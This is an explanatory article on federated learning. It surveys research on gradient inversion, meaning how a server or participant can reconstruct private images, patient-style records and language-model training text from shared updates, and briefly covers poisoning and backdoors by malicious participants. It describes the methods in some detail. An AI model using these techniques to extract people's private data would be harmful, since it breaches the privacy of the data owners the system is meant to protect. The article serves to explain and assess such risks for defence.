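# Federated learning by sharing model parameters: how data leakage and poisoning grow with model size

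## How federated averaging works and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many owners without pooling the data. Each owner, or participant, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model and sends that out for the next round. A keyboard maker can improve its word suggestions this way without collecting what people type, and hospitals can build a common model while keeping their patient records in-house. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced both the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg).

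In each round, a participant normally sends one number for each of the neural network's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. This list is called the update, whether it holds new parameters, the change in them, or a gradient (explained below). The number of parameters is the dimension, d. The two networks for recognising handwritten digits in the 2016 experiments had 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters; large language models have billions.

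Someone who reads an update may be able to infer the data behind it, and a participant who sends false numbers can corrupt the model for everyone. Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Cronus* that both risks grow with the number of parameters, d, which they call a curse of dimensionality, and conclude that participants should share something other than parameters. Whether the cause is size itself or something that often accompanies it depends on details of the training procedure.

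### One round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps. The server selects participants from those available; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then sends each of them the current parameters, w_t, and a training program. Participant k runs the program on its own n_k examples and ends up with slightly different parameters, w_k. The server gathers these results, and in the last step it replaces the old model with their weighted mean:

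w_(t+1) = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

Here n is the number of examples that the round's participants hold between them, so a participant with more data has more say.

Take a model with only two parameters, currently (1.0, 2.0), and three participants.

| Participant | Examples | Weight | Parameters after local training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | (2.0, 1.0) | (+1.0, −1.0) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (1.0, 3.0) | (0, +1.0) |
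| C | 600 | 0.6 | (0.5, 2.0) | (−0.5, 0) |

The first new parameter is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the second is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 2.2. The server sends out (0.8, 2.2) and the next round begins. Participants can also send the changes in their parameters, which average to (−0.2, +0.2) and give the same result when added to the old parameters. A's parameters changed the most but have little effect on the average, because A holds a tenth of the data.

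Averaging the parameters of two good neural networks doesn't necessarily produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. This is why FedAvg gives all participants the same starting model in every round, which means that any attacker among them also gets a full copy.

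### A gradient or many steps

A gradient is a list of d numbers, one per parameter, each giving how fast the model's error would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient, over and over. In the simplest federated variant, FedSGD, each participant computes one gradient g_k on its data and sends it, and the server takes the step:

w_(t+1) = w_t − η · Σ_k (n_k / n) · g_k

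where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A participant could equally take the step at home and send w_k = w_t − η·g_k. That hides nothing from an observer who knows η and the starting model, because g_k = (w_t − w_k)/η.

FedAvg lets participants take many training steps before sending their parameters to the server. A participant that goes through its n_k examples E times in batches of B takes E·n_k/B steps, so 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes make 240 steps. The difference w_t − w_k is then η times the sum of 240 gradients, each of which the participant computed at a different point that the server never sees. McMahan and colleagues wanted to save bandwidth, and their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-gradient approach. In *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey of privacy attacks, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) say the extra steps also help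 privacy, since the server sees only where local training started and ended.

That makes an attack harder but still possible, because the sum depends on the data and an attacker can try to simulate the missing steps. McMahan and colleagues noted that if a text model has a separate input for each word, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They expected a sum of many gradients from a dense network to be harder to attack, though still vulnerable. Avent and colleagues say that basic federated learning has no formal privacy guarantee. A successful reconstruction from a single gradient is weak evidence that an attack would work on a system that takes hundreds of local steps.

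### A few institutions or many phones

Federated learning among institutions ("cross-silo") typically involves 2 to 100 organisations. They are identifiable, have good network connections and plenty of computing power, and most take part in every round. Federated learning on phones ("cross-device") can draw on as many as ten billion devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that the server picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. The server cannot contact a particular phone, and a given phone will probably take part only once. At least 5% of the phones selected drop out.

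Both kinds are in use. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) cites production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and adds that the privacy guarantees a server is supposed to provide remain hard to verify. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) report that every production language model in Gboard, Google's keyboard, that learns from user data now does so through federated learning with differential privacy, which limits and blurs each person's influence. These models are small, and Xu and Zhang acknowledge that training large ones on phones strains current systems, so d stays modest in the setting with the most participants.

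Institutions have fewer such limits. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, describes eight pilot projects that it and three other American centres are running on a shared platform. In one, each centre will train on about 70% of its records, send the model weights back for merging, and test the updated model on the other 30%. Dana-Farber, also a member, says the combined data cover over a million patients. In drug discovery, Apheris, which supplied the technology, reports on its page *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* that AbbVie, Takeda and three other companies fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on more than 20,000 private structures and pooled only parameters.

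Fred Hutch presents the method as collaboration that does not compromise patient privacy, but *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists data-privacy risks among the method's trade-offs.

### The attackers

Whether such a system is safe depends on who the attacker is. Zhao et al. and Avent et al. both classify attackers by their position in the system and whether they follow its rules. Here, "server" means whoever controls the server, including an intruder.

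| Attacker | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Server that only observes | Every participant's update, in every round | Nothing |
| Server that alters the model | The same | The parameters, network design or training program it sends out |
| Participant that observes | Its own data, and the shared model in each round it joins | Nothing |
| Participants that send false updates | The same | Their own training data and their own updates |

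The server can see more than any other party. Unless cryptography hides the individual updates, it can study each one and follow an institution from round to round. A server that also breaks the protocol can do more, because participants train whatever model it gives them. It can choose parameters or add a layer to make the returned updates easier to decode. In 2019 Avent and colleagues described strong protection against such a server as a significant open problem.

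An observing participant sees only the shared model, but in a small group this can reveal a lot about what the others sent. Suppose A, in the example above, knows how many examples the others hold. It can subtract its own weighted contribution from (0.8, 2.2) and divide by the remaining weight of 0.9 to get (0.67, 2.33), the weighted mean of what B and C sent. If A and B share their parameters with each other, they can recover C's exactly. With 5,000 phones, the same subtraction gives only a weighted mean over the other 4,999.

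Participants who send false updates want to change how the model behaves, and usually aren't trying to obtain anyone's data. They may want the model to fail in general (untargeted poisoning), or to misbehave only on inputs they choose while working well otherwise (a backdoor). Avent and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels green cars as birds. An attacker can train honestly on local data it has corrupted, or write the false update directly. Writing the update directly is more powerful, because the numbers don't have to come from any training. The server can't easily check for false updates because it has agreed not to see the data that would reveal them.

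How much an attacker can do depends heavily on the malicious share, ε, which is the fraction of participants it controls. One dishonest company among five gives ε = 0.2, and it can take part in every round and adjust its attack as the model changes. One phone among 5,000 gives ε = 0.0002, and it probably takes part in only one round. To control 1% of 100 million phones, an attacker would need a million phones. Malicious participants can coordinate within a round or pass what they learned to accomplices in later rounds. Attackers can also combine positions, for instance by watching the server while controlling some participants.

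### Lengths and angles when d is large

Arguments that leakage and poisoning get worse as models grow rest mostly on two geometric facts about updates, viewed as vectors in d-dimensional space.

The first concerns length. If each coordinate varies independently around zero with standard deviation σ, the squared length is the sum of d squared coordinates, each σ² on average, so the length is about σ√d. With σ = 0.001 and the 1,663,370 parameters of the larger digit network, the length is about 1.29, although nearly every coordinate lies within 0.003 of zero. Chang and colleagues cite this accumulation of small differences as a weakness of judging updates by their distance from one another. Two honest updates with this spread lie about 1.82 apart. A false update that equals the honest average except for an error of 1.0 in one coordinate, a thousand times the normal spread, lies only about 1.63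 from each of them, so by distance alone it looks more typical than they do.

The formula makes length grow with d if σ, the spread per coordinate, stays constant. But if σ shrinks like 1/√d as models get bigger, the length does not change.

The second fact is that unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are typically almost exactly perpendicular. The cosine between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If we pick two directions independently at random, we can rotate the space so that the second lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of an arrow of length 1. The squares of the arrow's d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the cosine is typically of order 1/√d, which is about 0.1 at d = 100 and 0.001 at d = 1,000,000. A cosine of 0.05 between an update and a known direction would therefore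 be unremarkable at d = 100, but at d = 1,000,000 it would be fifty times what chance typically produces.

Real updates are not fully random, however. The participants train the same network from the same starting point on related data, so their updates partly agree, and many coordinates rise and fall together. Correlation leaves the average squared length at dσ², but it can ruin the estimate of the angle. What counts there is an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which updates vary appreciably. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th independent direction, one suitable measure is

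d_eff = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

which equals d when all the variances are equal. Now let a model have a million parameters, with a variance of 1 along 100 directions and 0.00001 along each of the rest. The effective dimension is about 121, and two independent deviations from the average update have a typical cosine of about 0.09. The parameter count would have suggested 0.001. How far the effective dimension of real updates falls below d has to be measured, and it may well differ between models and between early and late training.

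## Reconstructing images and records from an update

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training examples from an update. In the easiest case, where the update comes from a single example and the model's first layer is fully connected, the attacker only has to divide one part of the gradient by another. Larger batches and other kinds of layer make reconstruction harder, but the number of parameters does not reliably predict the difficulty.

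### Recovering one input by division

A fully connected layer multiplies its list of input values x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b, giving z = Wx + b. Each entry z_k is the output of one neuron. Let δ_k be the rate at which the model's error L changes as z_k rises; this is the neuron's error signal. Raising the bias b_k raises z_k by the same amount, so the bias gradient is δ_k. Raising the weight W_kl raises z_k by x_l times as much, so the weight gradient is δ_k · x_l. Dividing the second by the first leaves the input:

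x_l = (∂L/∂W_kl) / (∂L/∂b_k)

Suppose a record has the values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and the error signal at some neuron is 0.5. The participant sends a bias gradient of 0.5 and weight gradients of (0.10, 0.45, 0.25). The server can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover the record exactly, without knowing the label or the kind of data. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) extends the formula to layers without biases, where the attacker has to calculate the error signal from the layers above.

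An attacker can reconstruct a single record from the part of the update for any neuron with a non-zero error signal. A layer with a thousand neurons makes the update a thousand times longer than a layer with one, but for a single record the extra values mostly repeat the same information.

### How a batch mixes its records

Participants usually average the gradient over a batch of records. If a second record, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), has an error signal of 0.3 at the same neuron, the average bias gradient is 0.4 and the average weight gradients are (0.17, 0.24, 0.17). Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (0.425, 0.6, 0.425), a mixture of 62.5% of the first record and 37.5% of the second. With photographs, the result looks like the two images overlaid.

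Some neurons may still reveal a single record. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which keeps positive values of z_k and replaces negative ones with zero. A record that makes z_k negative has no effect on the error through that neuron, so it is not part of the mixture. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, division recovers that record exactly.

A wider layer offers more chances to recover a record from a neuron that only that record activated, but such neurons become rare very quickly as the batch grows. If each record activated each neuron independently with probability one half, a quarter of the neurons would respond to exactly one record in a batch of four, compared with about one in 52,000 in a batch of 20.

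### Gradient matching

Most image networks don't begin with a fully connected layer, but gradient matching works, at least in principle, on any network whose gradients the attacker can compute. The attacker starts with a dummy image, often random noise, and computes the gradient it would produce in the shared model. The attacker then measures how far that gradient is from the observed one, works out how each pixel affects the distance, and changes the pixels to reduce it. The attacker repeats these steps thousands of times.

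Suppose a model with one input predicts w·x + b, with w = 1 and b = 0. If the correct answer is 0 and the error is half the squared difference, the gradient with respect to (w, b) for an input x is (x², x). If a participant sends the gradient (4, 2), an attacker who guesses x = 1 gets (1, 1), whose squared distance from (4, 2) is 10. Guessing 1.5 gives (2.25, 1.5), at a squared distance of about 3.3, and guessing 2 gives an exact match.

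Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace the method to *Deep Leakage from Gradients* by Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), who recovered images from small networks with smooth sigmoid activations by searching for each image and its label together. A follow-up in 2020 showed that the attacker can usually read the label from the last layer's gradient first, which leaves only the image to find. In the same year, Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths. They also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because natural images have few of them, and recovered higher-resolution images from ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers. According to Valadi and colleagues, the core method has hardly changed since 2019, and later gains have come mostly from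 extra assumptions or knowledge about the data.

### Counting equations

One reason to expect larger models to leak more is that their updates give an attacker more equations for the same number of unknowns. A batch of 100 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels has 307,200 unknown values, 3,072 per image. A small network of 1.7 million parameters returns 1.7 million gradient entries, more than five equations for every unknown. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, state the general condition for reconstruction, which is that an update needs at least as many entries as the batch has unknown values and labels.

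That condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because many of the equations are redundant. Wang and colleagues give an extreme case, a two-layer network with no non-linear activation. Its gradient depends on the batch only through one weighted sum of the inputs, Σ r_i x_i, where r_i is the model's error on example i. With 500 hidden neurons, the gradient has 1,536,500 entries, but all their information about the 100 images is contained in 3,072 numbers, so the attacker gets a single blend of the images and cannot separate them.

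ReLU helps the attacker, but much of the redundancy in the gradient remains. *SPEAR* (2024) explains this redundancy through the rank of the gradient matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows. Each example adds a rank-one matrix, formed by multiplying a list of error signals by a list of inputs. A batch of B examples therefore gives a weight gradient of rank at most B, however wide the layer is.

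For 100 images and 500 neurons, the first layer's weight gradient has 1,536,000 entries, but a matrix of that shape with rank 100 has only 100 × (500 + 3,072 − 100) = 347,200 degrees of freedom. There are 357,200 unknowns, made up of 307,200 pixel values and 50,000 error signals. The 10,000 missing numbers form a 100 × 100 mixing matrix. The gradient confines the images to a 100-dimensional space, but many different sets of images in that space fit it equally well. For a batch of B records, the shortfall is B² at any layer width. With one record, the only missing number is the scale, which can be recovered from the bias gradient.

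*SPEAR* also shows how to find the mixing matrix. In a freshly initialised ReLU network, about half of each record's error signals are zero, whereas a mixture of several records has few zeros. The algorithm picks B − 1 neurons at random and finds the one combination that is zero on all of them. If a record leaves all those neurons inactive, the combination is that record's list of error signals, up to a scale factor that the bias gradient determines. The algorithm can recognise such a combination by its many other zeros.

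Using this attack, a server that only observed updates could exactly recover batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs, in roughly a minute per batch, from fully connected networks up to 2,000 neurons wide and nine layers deep. But the chance that a random pick of neurons is useful falls quickly as the batch grows. For a batch of B records it is about B/2^(B−1), which is one in 26,000 for 20 records and one in 18 million for 30.

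Convolutional layers, which most image networks use, give the attacker fewer equations. They slide small filters across the image and reuse the same weights at every position, so each gradient entry is a sum over positions. A layer of 64 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels over three colour channels, has 1,728 weights whether the image has 3,072 values or 150,528 (224 × 224 pixels). The attacker first reconstructs the layer's output by working backwards from the label, and Chen and Campbell add the equations that link this output to the layer's input. Even then, the system often has too few independent equations for a unique answer. Chen and Campbell propose scoring a network's vulnerability by this shortfall in rank, with each layer weighted by its position. Their experiments covered single images and networks of two to four layers.

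### A theorem about width

Wang and colleagues prove that a single gradient can identify a whole batch if the network is wide enough. They start with a two-layer network,

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x)

with m hidden neurons, an activation function σ and inputs of p values each. The weights w_j are random and every a_j equals 1/m. Up to a constant, the gradient for a_j is then

g_j = Σ_i r_i σ(w_j · x_i)

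In a wide network, the errors r_i barely depend on any one neuron, so each g_j is approximately the value of the same unknown function of w at a different random point w_j. The attacker can estimate that function's third derivatives by multiplying each g_j by a suitable cubic polynomial in w_j and averaging over the neurons. These derivatives form a three-way table that is a weighted sum of terms x_i ⊗ x_i ⊗ x_i, where each entry of a term is the product of three values from the same input x_i.

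The third power matters because of the mixing problem. Second derivatives would give an ordinary matrix, and many different sets of inputs produce the same matrix. A three-way table splits into terms of this kind in only one way, provided the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. (For ReLU the third-order term vanishes, and the proof uses the fourth.)

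The theorem assumes inputs scaled to length 1, labels of +1 or −1, and an activation whose relevant higher derivatives don't average out to zero, which excludes linear and quadratic functions. Let s be the smallest singular value of the matrix of inputs, a number that approaches zero as the inputs become nearly dependent. For a fixed activation, and leaving out logarithms and powers of B, the result is:

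- The batch size B may be at most of order p^(1/4).
- The width m must be at least of order p/s⁴.
- The root-mean-square error of the reconstructed inputs is then at most of order √(p/m)/s², and the labels come out exactly.

A wider network exposes more, in the sense that quadrupling the width halves the bound on the reconstruction error. The bound depends on the width relative to the size of the input. Adding layers raises the parameter count but doesn't change the bound, because in the construction for deeper networks the early layers only carry the input forward. Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether this is a limit of their proof or a property of the networks themselves.

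The conditions are also demanding. With the hidden factors set to 1, p^(1/4) is about 7 for the 32 × 32 images and about 20 for the 224 × 224 images. Similar records need a much wider network, since reducing s from 1 to 0.1 raises the required width ten-thousandfold. The main experiments used two artificial inputs and 5,000 neurons. The weights are random or chosen by the server, so the theorem has little bearing on a network late in training.

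Wang and colleagues nevertheless generalize from it, arguing that when an attack on a gradient fails, the search probably got stuck, because the gradient contains the information needed to reconstruct the data.

### Recovering a table of records

Many institutions train on tables of patient or customer records rather than images. An attacker can see whether a reconstructed photograph looks right, but a wrong row of numbers can look as plausible as a correct one. *SPEAR* is little help here because it works only when the batch has fewer records than each record has values, and tables usually have few columns.

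*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using a server that alters the model's parameters. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then responds to all records whose weighted sum is above some threshold, so two neurons with neighbouring thresholds differ only in the records between them. The server also sets the later layers to pass on every record's signal in the same way. After rescaling, it can subtract one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's, which cancels everything except the records between their thresholds. If there is only one such record, the difference is a multiple of it, and the same subtraction on the bias gradients gives the multiplier.

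The server checks whether a slice holds a single record by dividing it further in the next round and redrawing the last layer's weights, which changes every record's multiplier. If the new thresholds have separated all the records, the old slice's gradient is a combination of the new ones. If two records still share a slice, their proportions in the gradient will have changed and, with probability 1, no combination of the new gradients will equal the old one. The test requires the records in the slice to be linearly independent.

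Diana and colleagues tried this on a participant with 2,048 records from a US income dataset and a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The attack recovered all 2,048 records within 11 rounds and certified them in the twelfth, with no false records. An earlier attack of the same type needed 20 rounds, even with its key setting tuned to the data. After four rounds, it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't have told them apart.

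In the main experiments, the participant computed one gradient on its full dataset in every round and didn't inspect the parameters it received. A hospital that takes part in every round could give the server 12 attempts, but a phone that joins once would not. A small fully connected network is also a normal choice for a hospital's data. The attack doesn't need a large model; 1,000 neurons were enough for 2,048 records because the server could reposition the thresholds each round.

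Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended.

### Where attacks on images fail

A server that only observes gets much weaker results against a modern image network. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Geiping's version of gradient matching on sets of 64 images. Reconstructions got worse with larger batches, higher resolution and more complex networks. A single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from the smaller ResNet-18, the reverse of what equation counting predicts.

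Images were harder to reconstruct from the gradients of trained networks than from those of untrained ones. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of different images becoming more alike as training proceeds, so that a match is weaker evidence of which image produced it. Shared labels have a similar effect. In a batch of four, the reconstructions' structural similarity to the originals (SSIM, where 1 means identical) fell from 0.74 when all the labels differed to 0.41 when all four were the same.

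They also tested updates from several passes of local training and conclude that federated averaging itself resists gradient matching, but their figures support this only for a server that treats the update as a single gradient. With batches of 16, such a server reached an SSIM of 0.15 after one local pass and 0.13 after five. A server that simulated the local training with the right settings reached 0.51 and 0.53. These images are still poor, but the extra passes made them no worse. In ordinary federated learning the server sends out the training program, so it would normally know the settings.

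Valadi and colleagues studied which features of a network affect how well an attacker can reconstruct images. They gave the attacker the labels and an update from a single local training step, and chose target images that seemed easy to recover. The ResNet-18 tests used batches of 16 images. In the other tests, the update came from one image unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Network | Data | Result |
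|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | Recognisable images |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | CIFAR-10 | Nothing meaningful |
| The same, with normalisation statistics held fixed | CIFAR-10 | Recognisable images |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to small images | CIFAR-10 | Accurate images |
| Swin-T | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | Partial structure and colour |
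| Swin-T, two images | ImageNet | Almost pure noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Faint colour or noise |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR (object detectors) | COCO photographs | Noise or weak colour |

The first two rows are the most direct test of whether size causes leakage. The two networks have the same depth, width and capacity, but only one leaks. The difference is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance. During training these statistics come from the participant's own images, so the gradient depends on statistics of the images the attacker is trying to reconstruct. When Valadi and colleagues held the statistics fixed, the resistant ResNet became vulnerable. One of the detectors, YOLOv8-nano, then leaked faint outlines too, but the other two still resisted.

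They interpret the failures as a lack of usable information in the gradient, which is nearly the opposite of what Wang and colleagues concluded. As part of their evidence, they moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image and checked at each step whether a random move would have improved the match more. For the three detectors in training mode, the best of ten random moves did better than the step towards the true image in 88% to 97% of cases, so a search that starts from noise has almost nothing to guide it.

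But the true image still matches the observed gradient perfectly, so another method might find it even though gradient matching can't. *SPEAR* succeeded on fully connected networks by using the algebra of the gradient, whereas earlier attacks relied on searching. Its method doesn't carry over directly to the networks in the table, but nobody has shown that those networks are safe from every algebraic attack.

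The study also has practical limits. Valadi and colleagues used one target image per setting and judged success partly by eye. They also excluded attackers with a learned model of what the images look like. GradViT, an earlier attack that used such knowledge, reconstructed 224 × 224 images from a vision transformer. Valadi and colleagues also warn that small, low-resolution networks of the kind common in medical imaging resemble the ones that leaked.

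### What the attacker already knows

With that kind of help, it can be hard to tell what came from the update. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that searches only among the outputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet. The attack produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object, even when they replaced the real gradient with random noise and kept the label. The pictures therefore came from the generator and the label, and revealed nothing about the particular photograph.

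*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about finished models. It studies a 2022 attack that reconstructs training data from a classifier's final weights. In certain networks, training drives the weights towards a weighted sum of gradients, one for each of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The attacker searches for examples and coefficients whose weighted gradients add up to the observed weights.

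That puzzle has infinitely many solutions. One can replace an example x of weighting 1 with two examples, x + v and x − v, each of weighting 0.5. If both activate the same neurons as x and fall in the same class, their contributions add up to the original one, so the false examples fit the weights as well as the true one. If the training data have no component in some direction of the input space, as with images in which certain pixels are always black, v can be arbitrarily long in that direction. Refael and colleagues prove that two-layer networks then have solutions arbitrarily far from the real data.

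In experiments, an attacker who started the search at the wrong scale matched the update almost as closely as one who started at the right scale, but the resulting reconstructions were much further from the true examples. Adding a secret constant to every pixel before training spoiled the attack in the same way. Networks closer to convergence allowed more false solutions.

An update from one gradient step leaves less room for such substitutions. The server usually knows how many examples the update covers, and the model's errors determine how much each example counts, whereas both are unconstrained in the attack on finished weights. This is why *SPEAR* can recover a batch exactly without any information about what the images show. An update that sums hundreds of local steps lies between the two cases, and Refael and colleagues' proof doesn't cover it.

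## Recovering text from language-model updates

At first, text seemed much harder than images to recover from an update. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token as a vector. Gradient matching improves its guess in small steps, which works for images because a slightly wrong shade does little harm to a photograph. But a point halfway between the vectors for "aspirin" and "insulin" isn't a word, and a few wrong tokens can spoil a sentence.

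Early results fitted this view. LAMP, an attack from 2022, alternates gradient matching with rearranging whole tokens, and uses a language model to favour fluent text. *DAGER* (2024) reports that LAMP achieved a ROUGE-1 score of 73 when recovering single short sentences from GPT-2 gradients, but only 9 on batches of eight. ROUGE-1 measures how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and ROUGE-L for the longest run of tokens in the same order, with gaps allowed. The more successful attacks on text needed a server that altered the model.

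A language model's fixed vocabulary helps the attacker. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so a server that can test whether a particular token was in the batch can test all of them.

### What the embedding layer gives away

A language model begins with a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This is the embedding layer, and in GPT-2 each vector has 768 numbers. To read a token, the model looks up its row. This creates the leak that McMahan and colleagues noted for models with a separate input for each word: if participants train the table, the non-zero rows of its gradient list the tokens. A batch of 391 tokens leaves more than 49,000 rows at zero. (Some models also use the table to produce their output, which gives every row some gradient and makes the list harder to read.)

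The embedding gradient reveals which tokens a text contains but not their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the same list. The 2022 attack FILM rebuilt sentences by searching through likely orderings. Participants can prevent this leak by leaving the embedding table unchanged during fine-tuning, which *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes as standard practice. The newer attacks therefore don't use the embedding gradient.

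### Testing every token against the gradient

*DAGER* uses the attention layers, where tokens exchange information. Suppose the batch has T tokens in total, and write their vectors as the rows of a matrix Z. Each vector has h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. An attention layer multiplies Z by several weight matrices, one of which is the query matrix W_Q, giving Q = Z·W_Q. The gradient for that matrix is

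∂L/∂W_Q = Zᵀ · (∂L/∂Q)

As in a fully connected layer, the columns are weighted sums of the inputs, so if T is smaller than h, they lie in a subspace of at most T dimensions. If the error signals in ∂L/∂Q are linearly independent, the columns span the same subspace as the token vectors.

In a model of width 3, a batch of two tokens with vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) might produce a gradient with columns (2, −1, 1), (1, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 2). In each column, the third number is the sum of the first two, so the server can infer that both token vectors lie in the plane where this holds. It can then test every token in the vocabulary for the same property. The two true tokens pass, while a token with the vector (1, 1, 0) fails because 1 + 1 isn't 0. If the batch had a third token outside the plane, the columns would span all three dimensions and every token in the vocabulary would pass.

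*SPEAR* still had to find the right mixture within the subspace for images, but for text the server already has a complete list of possible vectors. A random wrong vector has zero probability of lying exactly in the subspace.

The server then puts the tokens in order using the second attention layer. In a decoder, which generates text one token at a time, each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the server can rebuild a sequence from its start. It takes a possible first token, adds each candidate for the second, runs the pair through the first layer and tests the result against the second layer's gradient. It keeps the pairs that pass and adds a third token. In one batch of 32 sequences on GPT-2, the first test reduced the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones.

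This attack recovered batches of eight almost perfectly from GPT-2 updates, without the labels or a language model to guess missing words. It also recovered a 512-token passage from a court case exactly, while LAMP scored 10 on the same passage. The server only has to observe the participant's update.

The method is weaker on encoders such as BERT. Each token in an encoder depends on every other token in the sequence, so the server has to test whole sentences, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. With batches of eight, *DAGER* scored 68 on CoLA, a collection of short sentences, and 37 on longer sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes.

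### Width sets the limit

The test works only when a batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden width, so the server can recover longer batches from a wider model. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences.

| Model | Hidden width | 16 sentences | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100 | 98 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99.7 |

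This is some of the clearest evidence that larger language models leak more, and *DAGER* predicts that the risk will grow as models do. But the number of tokens the test can handle depends on the model's width, not on its total number of parameters. Llama 2 7B has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but is only about five times as wide. Doubling the width doubles the token limit and roughly quadruples the weights in each layer, while doubling the number of layers adds parameters without changing the limit.

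The attack can still work when a participant trains for several local steps before sharing an update. As long as the embedding table stays fixed, the first attention layer receives the same token vectors at every step. Each step adds a new weighted sum of those vectors, so the total still lies in their subspace, and the server doesn't have to simulate the intermediate steps. The second layer's inputs shift as the weights change, but usually only slightly. When a participant trained GPT-2 on 16 sentences for 40 steps, the attack still scored 95. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score to 84.

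Training on a lot of text does protect the participant. All the tokens used during local training count towards T, and 64 film-review sentences were too many for GPT-2. Even at a width of 4,096, the exact test fails once a participant has trained on a few thousand different token vectors. A hospital that trains on thousands of notes before sending an update would far exceed that limit.

### Longer documents and noisy gradients

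Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, tried to recover text from a gradient that mixes many long documents. Their attack first scores tokens against each attention head's part of the query gradient and keeps the plausible tokens. It then builds candidate sentences with help from a language model. Finally, it computes the gradient each candidate would produce and repeatedly picks the candidate that best accounts for the part of the observed gradient not explained by earlier picks.

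They compared the attacks on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using IMDB film reviews cut to at most 512 tokens.

| Attack, ROUGE-L | 4 reviews | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *DAGER* | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| Li and Li | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |

Four reviews contain at most 2,048 tokens, half of GPT-J's width of 4,096, so the width limit can't explain why the older attack already performed poorly. It often mixed up reviews with similar openings. On short CoLA sentences, it still scored 85 at a batch size of 16, compared with 90 for the new attack. Li and Li say their new attack still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128 and works when participants take several local steps.

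Most of the improvement seems to come from the update itself, because removing the final comparison of gradients lowered the scores more than removing the language model did. However, a language model that favours fluent sentences might supply words that never came from the update.

Meerza and colleagues combine the subspace with gradient matching. Their attack adjusts dummy token vectors until they produce a gradient similar to the observed one, and penalises vectors that are far from the subspace. It then rebuilds the sentence by trying each remaining token in the next position and keeping the one whose gradient best matches the observed gradient. They report that the attack handles batches of up to 128 and outperforms earlier attacks on encoders, decoders and encoder-decoder models. The attacker can be an observing server or an eavesdropper, but must see each participant's gradient separately.

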